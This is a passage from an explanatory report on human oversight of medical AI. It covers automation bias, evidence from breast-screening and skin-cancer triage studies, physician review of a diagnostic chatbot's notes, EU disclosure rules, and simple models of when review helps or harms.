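Clinicians may defer to an AI system even after making their own first reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A department that has clinicians rate images before using AI could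 save the first rating and review cases where a clinician changed it without citing a new finding.

Forced justification requires clinicians to give a reason before they accept or reject the AI's output. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people stop and think. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying these techniques as a remedy for loss of skill, but do not test them. The closest clinical evidence in the earlier examples is the trial of the near-block on drug orders, but it did not test whether clinicians could spot an AI's wrong recommendation.

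Training is often recommended, but there is little evidence that it helps clinicians catch AI errors. Dennstädt and colleagues advise hospitals to start AI literacy programmes without delay, but do not measure whether such programmes help staff catch errors. In the ChatGPT trial, automation bias occurred even though all participants had received 20 hours of training. The training may still have reduced the number of errors they missed, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for medical students, notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias in students.

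General warnings may do little, since the clinicians in the chest X-ray research knew that the system was unreliable and still followed its wrong advice. A provider that relies on a warning in its training material to meet Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act would therefore have little evidence that its oversight is effective. Explanations of the AI's output do not reliably solve the problem either, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

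Regular sessions without AI are also only a recommendation. Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Doctors at the Polish centres worked in a roughly similar way, performing 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI. If the drop in detection was a real loss of skill, this ordinary unaided work did not prevent it. Planned practice with feedback might work better, but a trial would need to test that.

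Simulation would let staff practise working without AI while patients still receive care that uses it where it is useful. A hospital could add simulated cases with deliberate AI errors, which would also show how many of them its staff catch.

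## When does human review improve results, and when does it worsen them?

Human review improves an AI system's results when reviewers can tell which outputs are wrong, and worsens them when reviewers overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones. The best test compares a clinician alone, the AI alone, and the AI with a clinician reviewing its output. Most clinical studies don't test the AI alone, so they can show whether AI helps clinicians but not whether clinicians' review improves the AI's results.

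### Why a team can do worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested all three workflows. Results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

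People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. Both tasks used the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

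| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so overruling the AI either corrects an error or creates one. Accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so participants made four more mistaken overrides than correct ones per 100 reviews. With the bird photographs, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. Always accepting the AI's answer would have made accuracy four percentage points higher on the reviews and 17 points lower on the birds.

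Comparing clinicians who use software with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, because researchers identify the better one after the experiment. A hospital has to know beforehand whether its clinicians or its software will be more accurate, and this may differ between groups of patients.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain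 errors. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed the division in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

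In medicine, the trial by Goh and colleagues fits the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the written cases, well above the physicians who could consult it. The facts in those cases had already been collected and organised, whereas a model working alone in a clinic would have to get them from the patient, so the 92% may overstate how well it would do there.

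Whether AI outperforms radiologists can also depend on how the two are compared. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies of AI that reads breast images. The review measured performance by AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random image with cancer as more suspicious than a random image without it. In experiments where radiologists read a test set of standard mammograms, the AI's AUC was 0.87 and theirs was 0.81. When researchers instead compared the AI with radiologists' original readings for consecutive women in screening programmes, performance was similar. A hospital that relied on the test-set experiments could wrongly conclude that review by its radiologists would only worsen the AI's results.

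### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software used a risk score to send about 90% of examinations in the AI group to one radiologist instead of the standard two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists still read every examination and decided which women to recall for more tests.

The interval cancer, sensitivity and specificity figures in the table come from Gommers and colleagues, and the others from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

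| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | Baseline |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening than those without it (confidence interval 9% to 51%). In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, recall rates were similar, at 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

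In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers do not fall. With 6.4 cancers found at screening and the control group's 1.76 interval cancers, sensitivity would already be about 78%. The extra detections therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

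Some of those extra cancers may have been caught before the next screening round would have found them. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. However, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a particular concern for overdiagnosis. Harmless cancers are therefore less likely to explain most of the gain.

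MASAI shows that a programme using AI can drop the second radiologist for most women without losing accuracy. It doesn't show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone.

### PRAIM: a second look after the first reading

PRAIM, a German study, gives a better view of what radiologists and AI each contribute. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either found something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall her.

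Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support, made by the company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader had used it. The viewer had two functions:

- It tagged the examinations that looked least suspicious to the software as "normal".
- Its "safety net" gave an alert if a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

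The safety net let radiologists form their own judgement first, which should limit automation bias. It could add a suspicion but not dismiss one a radiologist already had. As in MASAI, the software never made the recall decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% increase (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

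Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. Two to three years of follow-up should show which rejections were mistaken.

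Radiologists also overruled the software in the other direction, recalling 1,905 women whose examinations it had tagged as normal. Of these, 20 had cancer.

| What radiologists did in the AI group | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind after a safety-net alert | 541 | 204 | About 3 |
| Recalled a woman despite a "normal" tag | 1,905 | 20 | About 95 |

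Radiologists found cancers in 20 women whose examinations had been tagged as normal, but the review took many hours. If both readers spent the average of 39 seconds on each of the 154,891 examinations, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. But the 20 women would have received a normal result despite having cancer.

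The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the groups were not comparable because radiologists chose which viewer to use. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of women with normal-tagged examinations, whereas automation bias would be expected to lower recall.

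The lack of random assignment weakens the whole study. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, so cancers were more common in the examinations read without AI. Adjusting for this changes the results considerably. Before adjustment, recall was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but some of the researchers worked for Vara, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

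Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern here than in MASAI. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and Eisemann and colleagues report that detection was 4% higher and recalls 4% lower than with two radiologists. The study also tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, both radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the examination to the conference even if neither had flagged it. That design rules out automation bias in the first two readings but saves no reading time.

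### DERM: a dermatologist's second read

Unlike the mammography software, DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can clear patients without a clinician looking at their images. It analyses photographs of skin lesions, taken with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, from patients whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it suspects cancer or pre-cancer, a National Health Service (NHS) dermatologist reviews the case.

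Health Tech Digital, a trade publication, reports that DERM has a CE mark under the MDR as a class III device, the highest risk class. The certification lets hospitals use it autonomously to clear benign lesions. They can also add a "second read", in which a dermatologist checks the images remotely before the patient is discharged. According to a consultation document from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, the manufacturer's own dermatologists do the second reads.

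NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts the price of a DERM assessment at £30 per referral and of a second read at another £17. The academic group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read could raise this to about 98%. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge.

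The table gives a rough estimate of what the second read adds for 1,000 patients. It uses NICE's figure that about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, and a specificity of 70%, the lower of the two figures from the trusts. It assumes that the second reader checks only the cases marked for discharge.

| Per 1,000 patients | DERM alone | DERM with second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, out of 60 | 3 | About 1 |
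| Patients discharged from the urgent pathway | 661 | About 330 to 400 |
| Patients who still need a dermatologist's assessment | 339 | About 600 to 670 |
| Cost of second reads | None | About £11,200 |

In this example, the second read finds about two more cancers, at roughly £6,000 each. The bigger drawback may be that 260 to 330 extra patients stay in the urgent pathway. England has a shortage of dermatologists, so these patients compete for appointments with each other and with people who have painful conditions such as psoriasis. The numbers come from different studies, and a real service could get quite different results. NICE also quotes a specificity of 42% from company data, and with that figure DERM alone would discharge only about 400 patients.

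So few cancers remained that almost none of the overturned cases can have been cancer. Overturning DERM's decision could still be right in some cases, because DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion and a dermatologist may notice another condition that needs treatment. But most of the second reader's work doesn't serve its main purpose, which is to prevent missed cancers.

Estimates of DERM's accuracy without the second read vary by data source. The first row of the next table comes from the company's records of NHS services, and the other rows come from published studies. NICE discusses all of them.

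| Source | DERM's sensitivity for cancer | DERM's specificity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, April 2020 to November 2023 | 97% | 42% in the company's economic model | None |
| Study at two NHS trusts (2023) | 96% to 100% | 70.1% to 73.4% | None |
| DERM-005 (2024) | 94.0% | 73.3% | Remote dermatologists: 97.0% and 71.9% |
| DERM-003 (2023) | 96.0% | 45.0% | Face-to-face dermatologists: 93.8% and 77.4% |

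The company's records cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome usable for calculating sensitivity. The published studies are smaller, and publication alone does not make them independent of the company. Neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 tested whether DERM was equivalent to dermatologists. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist's opinion decided whether lesions without a biopsy counted as cancer. NICE's committee concluded that nothing suggested DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is weaker than evidence of equal sensitivity.

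The press article *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) reports a negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who do not have cancer) of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for face-to-face dermatologists. The comparison is fair only if DERM and the dermatologists saw similar patients, because negative predictive value depends heavily on how common cancer is in the group. If only 1% of patients had cancer, a test that cleared everyone would score 99%.

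In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for NHS use on the condition that researchers collect more evidence over three years. It required a healthcare professional's review for people with black or brown skin. For other people, it asked for this review only where necessary. It also asked for regular monitoring. People with black skin made up 0% of participants in DERM-003 and 1% in DERM-005, the two comparative studies.

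The requirement is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. The company says that healthcare professionals are also less accurate with lesions on darker skin. If so, the reviewer may miss the same cancers as the software, or send more healthy patients for tests.

NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. Meanwhile, the NHS has moved towards less human review. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England advised hospitals in December 2025 to switch to autonomous use once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". This leaves each hospital to decide how much evidence is enough.

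### g-AMIE: a physician edits the AI's notes

A conversational AI can talk to the patient and leave the decisions to a physician who reviews the case later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE chatbot. g-AMIE takes the patient's history but has instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can edit both, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this whenever there is time, whereas in the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, a physician had to watch every conversation live.

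The researchers used 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For each case, g-AMIE, a primary care physician with a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each carried out the first step separately. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, so the study in effect compares the AI's work with and without human review.

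g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A Google model scored these answers, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. They improved the younger physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. Reviewers helped more when the first draft was weaker, which is consistent with the meta-analyses.

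Some of the apparent damage from editing may reflect disagreement about what makes a good note. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and some edited with billing in mind. The raters may have wanted the deleted material. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing.

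Average quality can also hide valuable corrections. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Interviews and a review of the edits suggested that physicians consistently corrected invented or incorrectly recalled details. They also often added urgent tests or advised a higher level of care. An edit like this that prevents a serious delay could outweigh several that make a list of diagnoses slightly worse, but a study with actors cannot measure that.

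Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though this figure is approximate because the consultation times came from an earlier study. The physicians found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. In a busy clinic, a tired reviewer might approve notes without reading them closely, which would save more time but defeat the purpose of the review.

The study has other limits. The clinicians in the comparison groups weren't trained to take a history by text while withholding advice, which goes against how physicians normally work, and Google both developed and tested the system. The results give reason to doubt that editing necessarily improves an AI's diagnosis, but they don't show that clinics should drop the review. A licensed professional usually has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, so somebody has to approve it even if editing doesn't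 improve it.

### When review helped and when it hurt

Review helped most when it targeted a small group of cases with many errors. In PRAIM, the safety net sent radiologists back to fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Reading every normal-tagged examination was far less productive because they contained so few errors. A programme could keep some of the benefit by reviewing only normal-tagged examinations from groups in which the software has been tested little, as NICE requires for DERM.

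The reviewer's accuracy on the cases under review matters more than their overall accuracy. A radiologist who is less accurate than the software on average could still be more accurate on some images, such as those showing scars from earlier surgery. If a hospital can identify such cases in advance, it can send them to the radiologist and leave the rest to the software. If it can't, the radiologist has to guess when to overrule the software, as the participants did with the hotel reviews.

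Reviewers also need information that the AI lacks. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases could read the conversation but could not question the patient, and they told the researchers that this was a problem. They might have corrected more of g-AMIE's errors if they could have examined the patient in person or phoned them. A second dermatologist who sees only the same photograph as DERM is similarly limited.

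The effect also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to change. In the arrangement described here, DERM's second reader can keep a patient in the urgent pathway but does not remove anyone DERM has flagged. Such a review cannot directly cause a missed cancer, but it can send many healthy people to clinics. g-AMIE's reviewers could add or delete anything, so they could correct the AI's errors but also introduce their own. When a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital may prefer to let reviewers choose a more cautious option on their own but require a second opinion before they dismiss an AI warning.

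All of these conditions can change. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and an update can change both how often the software is wrong and which errors remain for people to find. A hospital that records each override and what later happened to the patient can check whether its reviewers still improve the current version's results.

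## Does information about a system's capabilities and limits make its use safer?

Information makes an AI system safer to use when it reaches someone who can act on it in time. For a clinician, such information is usually a short warning that applies to the patient she is treating. Most of the information that European law requires manufacturers to disclose is more useful to the people who choose, set up and monitor a system.

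### What the instructions for use must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must tell deployers in the instructions for use. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, although completeness and concision often conflict. Section 23 of Annex I to the MDR, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), already requires instructions for most devices, and they must suit the intended user's knowledge and training.

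| Information | AI Act, Article 13 | MDR, Annex I, section 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose | Intended purpose, medical indications, patient groups and intended users |
| Benefit | Not listed | Expected clinical benefits, where applicable |
| Accuracy | Tested and expected accuracy, with the measures used | Performance characteristics |
| Failure conditions | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may lower accuracy or create risks | Remaining risks, and what to do if the device malfunctions or its performance changes |
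| Results by patient group | "When appropriate" | Not listed separately |
| Explanation of outputs | What the system can provide, where applicable | Not listed |
| Human oversight | The measures under Article 14 | Not listed, but includes any special training users need |
| Changes and records | Planned changes, software updates and, where relevant, how to use the logs | Date and version of the instructions |

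A provider must disclose known circumstances that affect accuracy, and the words "when appropriate" do not qualify that duty. If a provider knows that its software misses more cancers in women with dense breasts, it would struggle to justify leaving that out, even though "when appropriate" might seem to let it omit poor results for one group of patients.

Article 13 does not require a system to explain each output. It also does not separately list the system's uncertainty about a particular patient, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) includes uncertainty in its summary of the duty. A provider could probably meet the accuracy requirement by reporting only averages.

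The AI Act will still add a requirement for some simpler products. The MDR lets manufacturers of class I and IIa devices omit instructions if people can use the device safely without them. Article 13 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so high-risk AI software in class IIa will need instructions once the rules apply in August 2028.

### A sample disclosure

The table gives a shortened disclosure for an invented product that marks possible fractures on wrist X-rays. All its figures are made up.

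| Item | Sample text | Could it change a decision on one patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For doctors in emergency departments examining adults | Yes, if the patient is a child |
| Accuracy | Marks 92% of fractured wrists and leaves 88% of unfractured wrists unmarked | Rarely, because the figures are the same for everyone |
| Patient groups | Marks 94% of fractured wrists in adults under 65, and 85% in older adults | Sometimes |
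| Failure condition | Marks only 70% of fractured wrists that are in a plaster cast | Yes |
| Oversight | The doctor can add or delete marks. If the analysis fails, the screen shows "not analysed" | Yes, if that message appears |
| Stopping | The department head can switch the software off. Doctors then read X-rays without it | No |
| Updates and logs | Version 3.2. The log records each result and the version that produced it | No |

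Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients who each have a 20% chance of a fracture, so 200 wrists are fractured. At the average accuracy, the software leaves 720 wrists unmarked, and 16 of those are fractured, or about 2%. If all the wrists were in casts, it would leave 764 unmarked, and 60 of those would be fractured, or about 8%. (This assumes that a cast doesn't change the number of false alarms.)

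A doctor who orders a CT scan whenever the chance of a fracture is above 5% would therefore order one after an unmarked X-ray if the wrist is in a cast, but not if it isn't. Older age alone would not change her decision, because older patients' chance of a fracture after an unmarked X-ray is about 4%. She would have to guess for an older patient in a cast, because the disclosure does not cover that combination.

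The warning about casts is useful because a doctor can see a cast. If the software failed on images from one type of X-ray detector, she probably wouldn't know which detector had produced the image. The hospital's technical staff would need the warning, ideally before anyone switched the software on.

### Why information ranks below design

The MDR puts information for safety last among the ways to control a risk, after safe design and protective measures such as alarms. The MDCG applies the same order to human oversight. Information comes last because a warning, unlike a good design, depends on people reading and following it.

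The wrist software could detect a cast and withhold its result, which would be a design measure, or analyse the image and display an alert, which would be a protective measure. If the warning appears only in the manual, the doctor must read it, remember it, notice the cast and act. Even if doctors managed each of these four steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work in only about 66% of cases.

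The software still finds 70% of fractures through a cast, and withholding the result would lose those detections. An alert would keep them but rely on the doctor to respond.

### Can a warning count as reducing risk?

Manufacturers usually assess risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. For each hazard, they estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be, then estimate both again after adding safety measures. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. European rules have changed on whether a warning may lower that second estimate.

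The international text treated information for safety as a way to control risk, but an annex to the European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), told manufacturers not to attribute any additional risk reduction to information given to users. This was because the EU directive then in force required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks, which implied that the work of reducing them was already finished. The certification company LRQA therefore says that a risk score should stay the same if the only new measure is a label or a warning in the instructions.

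Under the MDR's new wording, the third way to control risk is to provide warnings, precautions and, where appropriate, training. A separate sentence requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks. The consultancy NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* concludes that a warning may now count towards reducing a risk.

Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022) goes further and finds no remaining conflict between the MDR and the standard's 2019 edition. NAMSA disagrees on other points, such as whether manufacturers may ignore negligible risks. NAMSA advises manufacturers and van Vroonhoven works for one, Philips, so both have an interest in a reading that gives manufacturers more freedom. On warnings, though, the MDR's wording supports both.

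Van Vroonhoven distinguishes information for safety, which tells users what to do or avoid, from the disclosure of residual risk, which describes the danger that remains. "Do not rely on an unmarked X-ray if the wrist is in a cast" is information for safety, while "The software misses 8% of fractures" discloses a residual risk. The second statement may help a doctor decide whether to use the software, but the manufacturer can't count it as a safety measure to lower the software's risk score. Most of the performance figures that Article 13 requires are disclosures of residual risk.

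Under the 2019 edition, the manufacturer must also verify that its safety measures, including warnings, work. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards and certification body, points to the usability standard IEC 62366-1 for this. The maker of the wrist software could give doctors the instructions, show them X-rays of wrists in casts and count how many doctors take a second look at the unmarked X-rays. The test should take place a few weeks after the doctors read the instructions, because doctors who have just read a warning are more likely to remember it than doctors on an ordinary shift.

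The old ban on counting warnings as risk reduction excluded even warnings that work, but it stopped manufacturers from writing a warning where they could have improved the design. The current rule allows effective warnings to count, but it protects patients only if notified bodies insist on evidence that users follow the warnings.

### Do explanations, error rates and labels change decisions?

An explanation shows why a system produced a particular output, for example by colouring the part of an X-ray that influenced it most. This can help a doctor catch an error if the system has coloured the edge of a cast instead of the bone, but she is less likely to catch one if it has coloured the right bone and misread it.

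Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. The Columbia article reports that physicians tend to defer more to advice that comes with an explanation. A manufacturer should therefore test its explanations on wrong outputs as well as correct ones, and measure the decisions doctors make, because asking doctors whether they find the explanations helpful would not reveal the problem.

General statements about a system's reliability have not worked well, as the chest X-ray research showed. Ratings attached to each recommendation look more promising, but the follow-up to the ChatGPT trial tested them only together with a general accuracy score.

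Ratings of individual results can be expected to help more than an average error rate, because they can show a doctor which results to recheck. Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong. A doctor who knows only the average and rechecks 20 results at random will find about two of the errors. If the software can mark 20 results as doubtful and those include eight of the errors, she can find up to eight with the same effort. The other two errors then have reassuring ratings, and she may be less likely to question them.

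How users interpret a score can matter as much as its accuracy. For example, eCARTv5 could show the chance of deterioration, about 9 in 100, beside its high scores so that nurses do not read the scores as percentages. This would help nurses judge how urgent an alert is, but not whether it is correct.

A label or model card is a short, standard summary of what a system is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. It contains much of the information that Article 13 requires, in a form that lets a hospital compare products. The MDR supports such comparisons by requiring manufacturers that have a website to publish safety and performance information there and keep it up to date.

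Labels work best when someone turns the limits they describe into a rule. NICE did this for the skin-cancer software DERM when it required human review for people with black or brown skin. Individual clinicians then do not have to find the gap in the study data for these patients and decide what to do about it.

An accurate label can still mislead a hospital. Khan and Saeed point out that radiology and pathology software typically loses accuracy on equipment and patients unlike those in its training data. They also warn that manufacturers who build on another company's general-purpose model may not get the documentation they need. If that company later changes the model, the medical product could behave differently while its published figures stay the same.

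### What disclosure costs

The most obvious drawback of a notice is the time it takes to read. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination that the software had tagged as normal. A five-second notice would add about 13% to that time if it appeared on every examination, or a tenth of a second on average if it appeared on one in 50.

Frequent warnings also wear people down, as the MiniMed 670G's alarms did. The wrist software should therefore warn about a cast only when it detects one, even if it misses some.

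The law makes it hard to keep the list of warnings short. The MDR requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks, but another passage refers to residual risks that manufacturers are "required" to communicate, which suggests that some need not be disclosed. In 2019, BSI accepted both readings pending clarification from authorities, provided that manufacturers who left risks out documented their reasons. A cautious manufacturer will list every residual risk, so the warning about casts may appear many pages into the document.

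Disclosing a system's capabilities and limits can also lead doctors to trust it too much or too little. A performance figure of 92% may reassure a doctor whose hospital treats mostly older patients, for whom the software performs worse. A long list of rare failures may lead her to dismiss the software's correct marks. Both mistakes are easier to avoid when doctors are told how often a failure happens and how to recognise it.

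### Patients and other lay users

Article 13 is about informing deployers, who do not include people using a device on themselves at home. The MDR fills much of this gap by requiring instructions that lay people can easily understand and apply, and a design that reduces errors in handling the device and interpreting its results. The instructions must also tell users when to consult a healthcare professional. Where appropriate, the device must let users check that it is working, and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result.

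The AI Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The MDCG notes that this duty applies regardless of a device's risk class. Knowing this may stop a patient from mistaking a chatbot for a nurse, but it doesn't help the patient judge whether the chatbot's advice is right.

Lay users need instructions more than statistics. A doctor who knows that a device has a sensitivity of 90% can combine that figure with her examination of the patient, but someone using a symptom app at home usually has no other source of information. Khan and Saeed list false reassurance among the risks of patient-facing chatbots. An instruction such as "Call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, whatever the app advises" gives the user something to do even when the app is wrong.

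Warnings are also harder to time at home. Someone who starts taking hydroxyurea two years after reading the Omnipod 5 manual may have forgotten its warning about the drug, and her doctor may not know which pump she wears. The pump's app could ask about new medicines from time to time, and a pharmacist could check for the conflict when dispensing the drug.

### Putting information where people can use it

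Information belongs on the clinician's screen if it applies to only some patients and calls for a different action. For the wrist software, that means the age limit, the warning about casts and the "not analysed" message. The manufacturer can present these outside a manual, because BSI accepts that tooltips and online help may count as part of a device's documentation.

Information about average accuracy, results by patient group and test conditions is most useful before a hospital buys the system. The MDCG expects transparency to help deployers choose a system that suits their needs. A buyer can compare the test population with its own patients, ask for missing results and, before relying on the software, run it on local cases without showing clinicians the results. If the product depends on another company's model, Khan and Saeed recommend making that company's documentation a condition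 of supply.

After purchase, the hospital can check the software's performance against the same figures. If the manufacturer reports that the software marks 92% of fractured wrists and an audit of local cases finds that it marks 80%, the hospital has a reason to investigate. It needs the logs and version history to find out whether an update, a new X-ray machine or a change in its patients caused the difference.

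## How can the net effect of an oversight measure be estimated?

The net effect of an oversight measure is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. Two short models can estimate it, one for human review and one for stop mechanisms. Their numbers are invented for illustration, and a manufacturer would replace them with measurements from its own product.

### Review: errors caught and errors introduced

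Suppose software screens 1,000 patients, of whom D = 20 have a disease. Its sensitivity (Se) is 90%, so it finds D × Se = 18 of them and misses D × (1 − Se) = 2. A clinician then reviews every output. She catches a share c of the missed cases and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct detections. The number of sick patients found changes by:

c × D × (1 − Se) − w × D × Se

If she catches one of the two missed cases (c = 50%) but overturns one of the 18 correct detections (w = 5.6%), the net change in detections is zero.

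Review breaks even when c/w = Se/(1 − Se). The number of sick patients, D, cancels out, so it affects the size of the gain or loss but not whether review produces a gain. At 90% sensitivity the ratio is 9, so to break even the clinician must be nine times as likely to catch a missed case as to overturn a correct detection.

| Software's sensitivity | Break-even ratio c/w | Highest tolerable w if she catches half the missed cases |
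|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.0% |

As software becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake, so a review that helped with one version of a product could do harm with the next.

The result also depends on which cases the clinician reviews. If she reviews only flagged patients, c is zero, so she can remove false alarms but cannot add detections, and she may lose some. If she reviews only unflagged patients, w is zero, so she can add detections but may also add false alarms.

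### False alarms

The other N = 980 patients are healthy. With a specificity (Sp) of 90%, the software wrongly flags 98 of them and correctly clears 882. If the clinician dismisses a share r of the false alarms and wrongly flags a share a of the cleared patients, the number of false alarms changes by:

a × N × Sp − r × N × (1 − Sp)

Suppose she dismisses half of the false alarms (49) and adds 2% of the cleared patients (about 18). That leaves 31 fewer false alarms.

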